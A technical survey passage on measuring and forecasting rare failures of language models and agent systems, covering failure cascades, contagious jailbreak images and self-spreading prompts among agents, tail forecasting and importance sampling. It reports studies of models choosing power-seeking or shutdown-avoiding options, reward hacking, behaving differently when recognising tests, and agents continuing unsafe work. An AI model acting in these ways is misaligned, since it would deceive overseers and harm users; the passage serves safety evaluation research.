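The average doesn't show how much cascades vary. The table assumes that the number of failures each failure directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if each failure reached many agents and had a small, independent chance of affecting each one.

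| R | Average size | Chance that it ends with the first failure | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | infinite | 37% | 8% | 0.8% |

Near R = 1, many cascades end immediately and a few become very large. Each generation of failures is on average about as large as the one before, so a cascade that has grown by chance has little tendency to shrink. At R = 1, a cascade 100 times as large is only about ten times as rare. A tester who watches a few dozen cascades may see only small ones and badly underestimate the average size.

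*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies the same model to claims that spread among agents while they delegate and revise work. According to the paper, real cascades stay finite because agents are limited in number, in how much text each can read and in how much they can communicate.

Above R = 1, a cascade may grow until it runs out of agents to affect or someone stops it, but it can still die out early by chance. Let q be the probability that it dies out early. If the first failure triggers k others, all k of their cascades must also die out, which happens with probability q^k. Setting q equal to the average of q^k over the possible values of k gives an equation, and q is its smallest solution between 0 and 1. *EVOMAL* (2026) applies this standard result to coding agents. If k follows the Poisson distribution, the equation is q = e^(R(q − 1)), and the chance of unlimited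 spread, 1 − q, is 18% at R = 1.1, 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2.

If a deployment has 2.5 spontaneous failures a day and each failure directly triggers 1.1 more on average (R = 1.1), a runaway cascade starts about every two days. Making spontaneous failures ten times rarer extends that interval to about 23 days. Lowering R to 0.9 instead prevents runaway cascades, although the average cascade still contains ten failures. R is also easier to measure than a very small failure probability p, because a tester can plant failures instead of waiting for them. If R is near 1, counting the failures that 100 planted ones directly trigger gives an estimate of R with a standard error of about 0.1.

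R depends on both the agents and how they are connected. In the model of *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error passes along a connection with probability β in each round, and an affected agent recovers with probability δ. Errors grow at first if β times the spectral radius of the network exceeds δ. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents are connected, and it equals d if every agent has d connections. A network with one central agent connected to 100 others, and no other connections, has a spectral radius of 10, although its agents average only about two connections. A coordinator that talks to everyone can therefore make a system far more prone to cascades than an evenly connected system with the same average. The model closely reproduced the average spread of errors in test runs of language-model agents, but those runs did not measure how often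 errors start.

### Spread in simulated populations

The largest simulation of this kind is from 2024. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, studied how a manipulated image spreads among agents that chat in pairs and remember recent images. In each round, half the agents ask questions and the other half answer. An agent carrying the image passes it to its partner with probability β when asking, and any carrier loses it with probability γ. For a large population, the share of carriers c changes at the rate

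dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

A carrier asks in half the rounds and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ). The image disappears if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. The time to reach a given share grows only with the logarithm of the population. When every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, the image takes about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

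In Gu and colleagues' simulation of a million agents, nearly all showed the harmful behaviour after 27 to 31 rounds. The abstract describes a single infected agent, and they did start smaller simulations that way, but they started the million-agent run with 1,024 to save computation. By their equation, starting with one would have taken about 14 more rounds. Starting with 1,024 also practically rules out early extinction of the infection, which the equation doesn't account for because it treats the population as a smooth average.

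The spread was not always so complete. When Gu and colleagues allowed only very small changes to the image, it sometimes reached many agents but didn't make them behave as intended. Shorter memories also slowed the spread, because agents lost the image sooner. In one setting, cutting the memory from ten images to two reduced the share of agents showing the behaviour in round 16 from 78% to 54%. The agents all ran on one model, or on two in a further test, and Gu and colleagues had optimised the image for those models. Their results show how fast a deliberately designed failure can spread in a uniform population, but not how often a similar one would arise by accident.

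Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested more recent agents with messages that encourage the reader to adopt an idea or action and pass it on, using an automated search to find messages that spread well. In a chain of short meetings between two agents, the first agent passed the message on 61% of the time. Later agents passed it on 55% of the time if they had copied it into their standing instructions, but only 17% of the time if they had saved it in another file. Since 88% of later agents had copied it into their instructions, their average was about 50%. At that rate, each agent would have to meet more than two others for R to exceed 1.

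Success depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost total immunity. When agents met through a simulated social network instead of direct messages, the same search failed to produce a message that spread well. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. R can therefore fall from above 1 to nearly 0 when one paragraph is added to the instructions, and a value measured in one population may be badly wrong for another.

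These experiments began with messages built to spread. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, instead tested whether an agent will continue unsafe work that another agent has begun. They gave four models 20 scenarios each, first as normal tasks and then with a record of unsafe work already under way. The models carried out the harmful action in 0–5% of the normal tasks and in 40–95% when the record was included. If the higher rates held, R would be between 0.4 and 0.95 if each failing agent's work reached one other agent, and between 0.8 and 1.9 if it reached two.

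The real values may well be lower. Wu and colleagues generated the records with a modified model and inserted them as if they were the agent's own earlier work, which an agent may trust more than a message from a stranger. They did not observe a cascade. The 20 normal tasks are also too few to measure a rare failure, because a model with no failures in 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

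Parallel test runs may not be independent. In their other experiment, Wu and colleagues inspected 14 public set-ups for evaluating agents, looking for ways that separate runs could exchange information. In one widely available coding set-up, two runs in separate containers shared a network by default, and the researchers could send data from one to the other using only the tools an agent would have. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network closed this path. No language model took part in the check, so it doesn't show whether agents would find the path.

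## Extrapolating from small evaluations to large deployments

A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of the failures that occur once in a million queries, but it can show how close the model came to failing on each query. If the queries that came closest get closer to failure in a regular way as the test grows, a developer can extend that pattern to the size of a deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, turned this idea into a method. The method measures closeness by the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a fixed query x produces the target behaviour when the model samples its answer. In all the paper's experiments, a single model answered one prompt at a time.

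### Three kinds of risk

Suppose users send n queries from the same distribution as the m queries in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues define three risks:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold τ, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(x_n)), which extends the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to queries with different probabilities.

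All three follow from one curve, Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(n) is the forecast of the worst-query risk. The behaviour frequency is 1/n for the n at which Q(n) = τ. Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment, drawing elicitation probabilities at random from the curve.

### Fitting and extending the line

The evaluation shows Q(n) only up to about n = m, so the rest has to come from extrapolation. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

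ψ = −log(−log p(x)),

using natural logarithms. Higher probabilities give higher scores. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a score can take any value, so a straight line through the scores never predicts an impossible probability. They then take the ten highest scores and match each with its survival probability S, the share of queries that score higher. For the i-th highest of m scores, S is about i/m. Finally, they fit the line

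log S = aψ + b

by least squares, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. Converting back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) gives Q(n).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Just as averages of many independent measurements tend towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of what they measure, maxima tend towards one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, once scores are high enough, each fixed increase in score cuts the share of queries scoring higher by the same factor. The logarithm of that share therefore falls in a straight line as the score rises.

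Testers can't work out from the theory which family applies or how large a sample has to be before the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with training, which makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it. A model's prediction error falls as a power law when developers use more computing power for optimisation, and picking the worst of a larger number of queries is also a kind of optimisation.

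Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 evaluation queries implies that one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^-4. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 0.41 to the score. This multiplies the exponent of the probability by two-thirds, from −6 to −4 to −2.67 and so on.

| Queries n | Score | Elicitation probability Q(n) |
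|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% |

The average elicitation probability along this curve is about 1.3 × 10^-6, so the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 12%, even though the worst of those queries probably elicits a failure in only a few percent of its answers. About 90% of that risk comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, on which the evaluation has almost no data.

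The behaviour frequency is very sensitive to the slope. In the example, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 0.5 at about one query in 2.4 billion. If the one-in-100 query had an elicitation probability of 3.2 × 10^-6 instead of 10^-6, the line would rise more slowly and reach 0.5 only at one query in 130 billion. The higher elicitation probability in the evaluation would therefore make the forecast frequency about 55 times lower.

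### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. Each query was designed to elicit a piece of harmful information. Jones and colleagues then calculated the probability that the tested model would answer with one specific sentence containing that information, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic developed them. For the worst-query risk, they divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

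A separate set of tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that prepare a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions that each had two options. In the misaligned option, the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

Jones and colleagues compared their Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which extrapolates from typical queries because it fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

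| Forecast | From evaluation to deployment | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 100–1,000 to 10,000–90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word in that sentence | 100–1,000 queries to frequencies below 1/m | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1,000 to 10,000–500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 100–1,000 to 10,000–90,000 queries | 0.06 | 0.12 |
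| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 100–1,000 queries to frequencies below 1/m | 1.05 | 4.1 |

High probabilities leave little room for a large error on this scale, so the small errors for misaligned choices don't mean that the method works 30 times better there. If a model chooses the misaligned option 90% of the time, a forecast of 50% is off by only 0.26 orders of magnitude. Developers most need a forecast when no evaluation prompt has made the misaligned option the more likely one. In those cases, the method's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

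For the harmful sentences, the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Most forecasts were therefore informative, but if the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

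An underestimate is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts for harmful sentences and 24% for misaligned choices, while the log-normal baseline underestimated it in 72% and roughly 90%, respectively. For the frequency of harmful key words, the baseline's error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude when the evaluation was expanded from 100 to 1,000 queries. The extra queries were mostly typical ones and probably added little information about the tail.

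One specific sentence is a poor stand-in for all harmful answers, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword. They extrapolated to at most 10,000 queries, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above 0.5 in the deployment set, the forecast predicted the rise above 0.5 75% of the time.

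The forecasts also helped somewhat in planning red teaming. A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many queries or an expensive one write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of cases, against 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

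### New wordings of known requests

Angell and colleagues improved on the fixed sentence by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any answer that their judge counts as harmful. They had the model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

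1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set, but this was an easy test of extrapolation. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the random split almost certainly put rewordings of every request in the evaluation set, so the forecasts covered only new wordings of the same requests. The formula also predicts zero risk for any n if no evaluation query exceeds τ, because F(τ) is then 1. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the method of Jones and colleagues, which would estimate the tail beyond the evaluation data.

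Angell and colleagues report a large effect of wording, based on the same rewordings. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 × 10^-12 for one request and 1.5 × 10^-3 for the riskiest of the request's 25 rewordings. The gap comes partly from picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates, and no direct test could confirm a probability as low as 5 × 10^-12. But the difference remained large when Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 100 requests without importance sampling.

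| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | With the riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

### From 90,000 queries to billions

Jones and colleagues suggest that their method could extend seamlessly to billions of queries, because this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They validated it over at most three orders of magnitude. Their aggregate-risk forecasts covered deployments of up to 500,000 queries, but these deployments reused the same 100,000 queries and so contained no rarer ones.

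On the logarithmic plot, the ten highest of 1,000 scores cover a single tenfold range, from one query in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for 90,000 queries extends the line by about twice that length, and a forecast for a day of 2.5 billion messages by more than six times. An error in the slope affects the forecast more as the line gets longer. In the red-teaming tests, Jones and colleagues found that the forecasts tended to be too high, and that this bias increased with longer extrapolations. A developer who wanted to stay within the tested extrapolation factor of about 1,000 would need 2.5 million evaluation queries to forecast that day. This is far fewer than direct testing would take, although each query may need hundreds of sampled answers.

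Even a short extrapolation can fail on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

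Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. One is chance variation in the highest evaluation scores, which makes a forecast from the top ten scores too high on average. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Another is that the tail may not be straight. If the scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low.

The most serious cause is a rare kind of query that is missing from the evaluation. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a kind that the model handles badly. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. The line is then fitted only to the common queries, so fitting it more carefully doesn't help. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, so those queries probably varied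 less than real users' queries, and rare kinds mattered less.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its highest scores follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. With a small model that had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training requires scores for a large set of queries, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

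### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. Two queries of a new and dangerous kind in every n are enough to cause this difference.

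If deployment queries are at most ρ times as likely as evaluation queries to exceed any given high score, a developer can correct for the difference by forecasting for ρn queries instead of n. In the worked example, ρ = 10 raises the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. However, it is hard to find a value of ρ that will hold in deployment.

Extrapolation is especially difficult when users adapt. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who send queries without learning from the replies. A real attacker can reword a request after a refusal, keep what works and publish it, so a wording that was one in a billion can become common within days. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on several artificial distributions of prompts, and the estimated probability of very long or repetitive answers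 varied substantially between distributions. The paper presents its results as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

Changes in ordinary use appear to matter less, at least for common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the next model write a new reply to the user's last message. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and in real use after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones.

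The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing what the developers intended, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment to find the causes of such errors. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. The change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

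On average, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more useful when behaviour had changed, giving the better estimate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started using the method alongside targeted tests and red teaming.

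None of this shows how much changes in use affect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur about 75,000 times a day. They also excluded business customers, API traffic and Codex, where agents do much of their work.

### Models that recognise a test

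A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the most advanced models can often tell the difference. This ability is hard to measure, because 11% of the variation in the results depended on which model had written the examples of real use, and this could change the ranking of the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activations could pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

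Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, so the effect is possible. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

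The error in a forecast depends on the share of evaluation queries that the model recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of them and never fails on those, the evaluation is effectively a tenth of its size, and setting ρ to 10 corrects for this. If it recognises 99.9%, only about one query in an evaluation of 1,000 provides evidence about real use. If it recognises all of them, a larger evaluation doesn't help.

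Using real conversations reduces the problem. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecast to live traffic, where there is no test to recognise. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability as it rises and estimate how much longer the deployment can safely continue, although users would already be exposed to the risk.

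## Importance sampling experiments on language models

Forecasting from an evaluation requires the elicitation probability of each query, and a few hundred sampled answers are too few to measure a probability of 10^-6. Importance sampling can sometimes measure it with about a thousand. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, samples from this altered version, called the proposal model, and reweights each sample to correct for the alteration. All the experiments in this section used single language models answering one prompt at a time, not interacting agents.

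### The estimator

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let f(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is a sum over all possible replies:

p = Σ P(y) f(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × f(y).

The right-hand side is the average of w(y) f(y) over replies from the proposal model, where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight. The tester therefore draws n replies from the proposal model and computes

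estimate = [w(y₁) f(y₁) + … + w(y_n) f(y_n)]/n.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages p over many repetitions of the test. This holds even for a crude proposal model, as long as it can produce every failing reply that the original model can. Both P(y) and Q(y) are products of token probabilities, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the weights.

Suppose p = 10^-6 and the proposal model makes every failing reply 100,000 times more likely, so it fails 10% of the time. Each failing reply has a weight of 10^-5. About 100 of 1,000 samples will fail, and the estimate will be about 100 × 10^-5/1,000 = 10^-6. Only the number of failures is uncertain, so the relative error is √(0.9/100), or 9.5%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 111 million samples for the same relative error.

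Real weights are not all equal. Let r be the share of the proposal model's replies that fail, and let D be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. The relative error is then

√((1 − r + D)/(rn)),

which is equivalent to a formula that Yang and colleagues derive. A good proposal has a high r and a low D. The ideal one is

Q*(y) = P(y) f(y)/p,

the original model restricted to its own failures. Every sample from it would fail and have weight p, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but it shows what to aim for. A proposal should make all failures more likely by the same factor and keep their proportions as they were.

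### Precise estimates that are wrong

Suppose half of the failure probability in the example comes from replies in English and half from replies in French, and the proposal model never writes French. The proposal model still fails 10% of the time, but each failing reply now has a weight of 5 × 10^-6. The estimate is about 5 × 10^-7, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 9.5%. Increasing the number of samples to 100,000 reduces the apparent error to below 1% but does not correct the estimate.

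This proposal doesn't meet the condition for an unbiased estimate, but meeting it would barely help. Suppose the proposal model gave the French failures a total probability of one in a million. A test of 1,000 samples would then have a 0.1% chance of drawing one. That sample would have a weight of 0.5 and raise the estimate to about 5 × 10^-4. The estimate would therefore be half the true probability in 999 tests out of 1,000, and 500 times too high in the other. The average over all tests would be correct, but a developer usually runs only one.

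The standard warning sign of trouble is a low effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

(w₁ + … + w_n)²/(w₁² + … + w_n²).

If 100 failing samples have equal weights, their effective sample size is 100. If one of them has 99 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 4, because half of the estimate depends on a single reply. The tester can see this problem and draw more samples or change the proposal. In the French example, however, the 100 English failures have equal weights, so the effective sample size is still 100. The formula uses only the replies the tester has drawn, so it can't reflect a kind of failure missing from them. Another common check is whether the average weight of all samples, failing or not, is close to 1. Leaving out the French failures lowers that average by 0.0000005,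 too small a change for a test of this size to detect.

Importance sampling also becomes harder for long replies, because the weight of a reply is the product of one ratio per token, P's probability divided by Q's, and small differences multiply. Suppose that, among failing replies, the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. D is then e^(0.04T) − 1 for a reply of T tokens. For 50 tokens, D is 6.4, and a proposal that fails 10% of the time needs about 7,300 samples for a relative error of 10%. For 500 tokens, D is about 5 × 10^8, and the same accuracy takes nearly 500 billion samples, far more than the 100 million that naive Monte Carlo needs at p = 10^-6.

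In weight collapse, a handful of samples carry almost all the weight, which usually produces underestimates. In the 500-token example, a typical weight is about 22,000 times smaller than the average weight, because the average depends on very rare, very large values that a test of ordinary size won't contain. The weight for a run of many agents is a product of even more ratios.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

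Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. The model always chose the highest-scoring next token, so the input determined the output. The event was that the model chose one particular target token. These events are harmless, but they can be identified without a judge.

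For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton estimated reference probabilities by running the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so that naive Monte Carlo would nearly always return zero. The reference probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10^-9 turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, giving a relative error of around 50%.

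They built two importance samplers, both of which change the distribution of inputs and leave the model alone. One treats each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much token x at position i would raise the target's score on average, calls this s_i(x), and sets

Q_i(x) ∝ P_i(x) e^(s_i(x)/T),

where a lower T means a stronger push towards helpful tokens. The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores, so the sampler updates them in turn.

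Such a sampler misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two input tokens match. The other sampler scores the input x as a whole and uses Q(x) ∝ P(x) e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score. Q can't be sampled directly, so the sampler takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it uses gradients to help propose a replacement for one token, then accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which ensures that a long enough walk visits inputs in proportion to Q.

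The rival approach extrapolates from activations, the numbers the model computes internally, instead of looking for failing inputs. Wu and Hilton recorded the final vector of activations for each random input and split it into two parts that were uncorrelated across inputs. They treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this would give 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would make the model output the target. As a simpler baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

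Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods on average. Of the extrapolation methods, recombining activations did better, and the one based on a normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The sampler that treats positions separately did better than the random walk on smaller models but worse on larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The ranking of the samplers also varied with the inputs. Treating positions separately worked much better on random Spanish text, while the random walk worked better on strings of hexadecimal digits.

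These scores make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton passed each estimate x through a fitted curve, ax^c + b, before scoring it. They fitted the curve for each token using the reference probabilities of the other 255 tokens, which a developer estimating the probability of a new failure would not have.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless see more promise in extrapolating from activations, because importance sampling can't work without finding examples of the failure. They imagine a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the outputs as random, however, easily gives an estimate of 2^-256. Their practical example is a model that looks for signs of real deployment and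 misbehaves only when it finds them. A tester might never construct an input that triggers the misbehavior, but could perhaps still estimate how likely such an input is.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues fixed the input and let the output vary, as a chatbot's output does. The event they studied was an answer that a judge model scored as harmful. They used the same 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models as the repeated-sampling test in the first section. Apart from Phi-4, these models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

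To build a proposal, they first record the model's activations at one layer on safe and unsafe prompts or replies. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely, and larger multiples have a stronger effect. But strong steering also produces harmful answers that the original model would hardly ever write. These answers have tiny weights, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

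Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original:

- At each token, the proposal mixes the steered probabilities with the original ones. If the original model's share is α, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α, so the weight of a reply can't become infinite.
- After a set number of tokens, the original model takes over. Every later ratio is exactly 1, so the rest of the reply adds nothing to the spread of the weights.

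The second adjustment works well for refusals if a model that starts complying with a harmful request usually continues. It would help less with an agent whose failure depends on one unusual action late in a long task.

To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues sampled answers to a tenth of the requests under many combinations of these settings. They picked the combination that gave the harmful answers the highest log-probability, weighted by each answer's importance weight. This approximates the combination closest to the ideal proposal Q*. They then used that one proposal for all of a model's requests.

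With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with reference values from 10,000 samples of the unmodified model. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo, and they could estimate probabilities near 10^-4 with 500 samples. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for two unrequested failures, sycophancy and hallucination. They used 20 innocent but leading questions for each failure, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination.

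The references limit what this agreement can prove. With 10,000 samples, the lowest nonzero reference is 10^-4, from a single harmful answer, which is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a reference of zero. Judging by the repeated-sampling results, this removes about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, the two safest models, even though these requests most need a rare-event method. The omission also distorts the remaining comparisons. A request with a true probability of 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and if it does, its reference is at least ten times too high, so an accurate estimate would look like an underestimate.

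The method's estimates below 10^-4 can't be checked against anything. The estimate of 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 on one request could mean that the model is almost perfectly safe on that request, or that steering never reached the failing answers Phi-4 would most naturally give.

Importance sampling also makes errors by the judge more damaging. In the worked example, the 900 samples that do not fail have an average weight of about 1.1, because the weights of all 1,000 have to average about 1. If the judge wrongly flags one of these harmless replies, the error adds about 10^-3 to an estimate that should be 10^-6. Comparing the estimates with brute-force sampling doesn't expose such errors, because the same judge marked both sets of replies. A tester can look for them by reading the flagged replies with the largest weights first, and there will usually be few of these replies.

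Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't apply the method to a model available only through an API. It also requires examples of the behaviour, which are easy to obtain for harmful answers but not for a failure that nobody has seen. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations, with a second model playing the user, but they have not tested this.

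### Tilted distributions

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is again fixed and the output random, but the method comes from statistical physics and involves no second model. The authors start with a score φ(y) for each complete reply and define a tilted distribution,

P_λ(y) = e^(−λφ(y)) P(y)/Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours replies with high scores. At λ = −0.5, for example, the tilt makes a reply that scores 20 points more than another e^10, or 22,000, times more likely relative to it. Between replies with equal scores, the tilt leaves the original odds as they were, which is what the ideal proposal does among failures.

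A language model can't write from P_λ directly, because the score is known only once the reply is complete. Dorman and colleagues instead move from reply to reply in a Markov chain. At each step they cut the current reply at some point and let the model write a new ending. If replies have a fixed length and the cut is equally likely at any point, they accept the new version with probability

min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))),

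and otherwise keep the old one. Improvements are always accepted and large setbacks rarely, so the chain drifts towards extreme replies and then stays among them. Successive replies share their opening words, so 1,000 steps provide less information than 1,000 independent samples.

They run chains at several strengths λ₁, …, λ_K, which together cover the range from typical to extreme replies. A technique from chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, then combines the results. If a share α_j of the samples comes from strength λ_j, the weight of a reply is

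w(y) = 1/[α₁ e^(−λ₁φ(y))/Z(λ₁) + … + α_K e^(−λ_Kφ(y))/Z(λ_K)].

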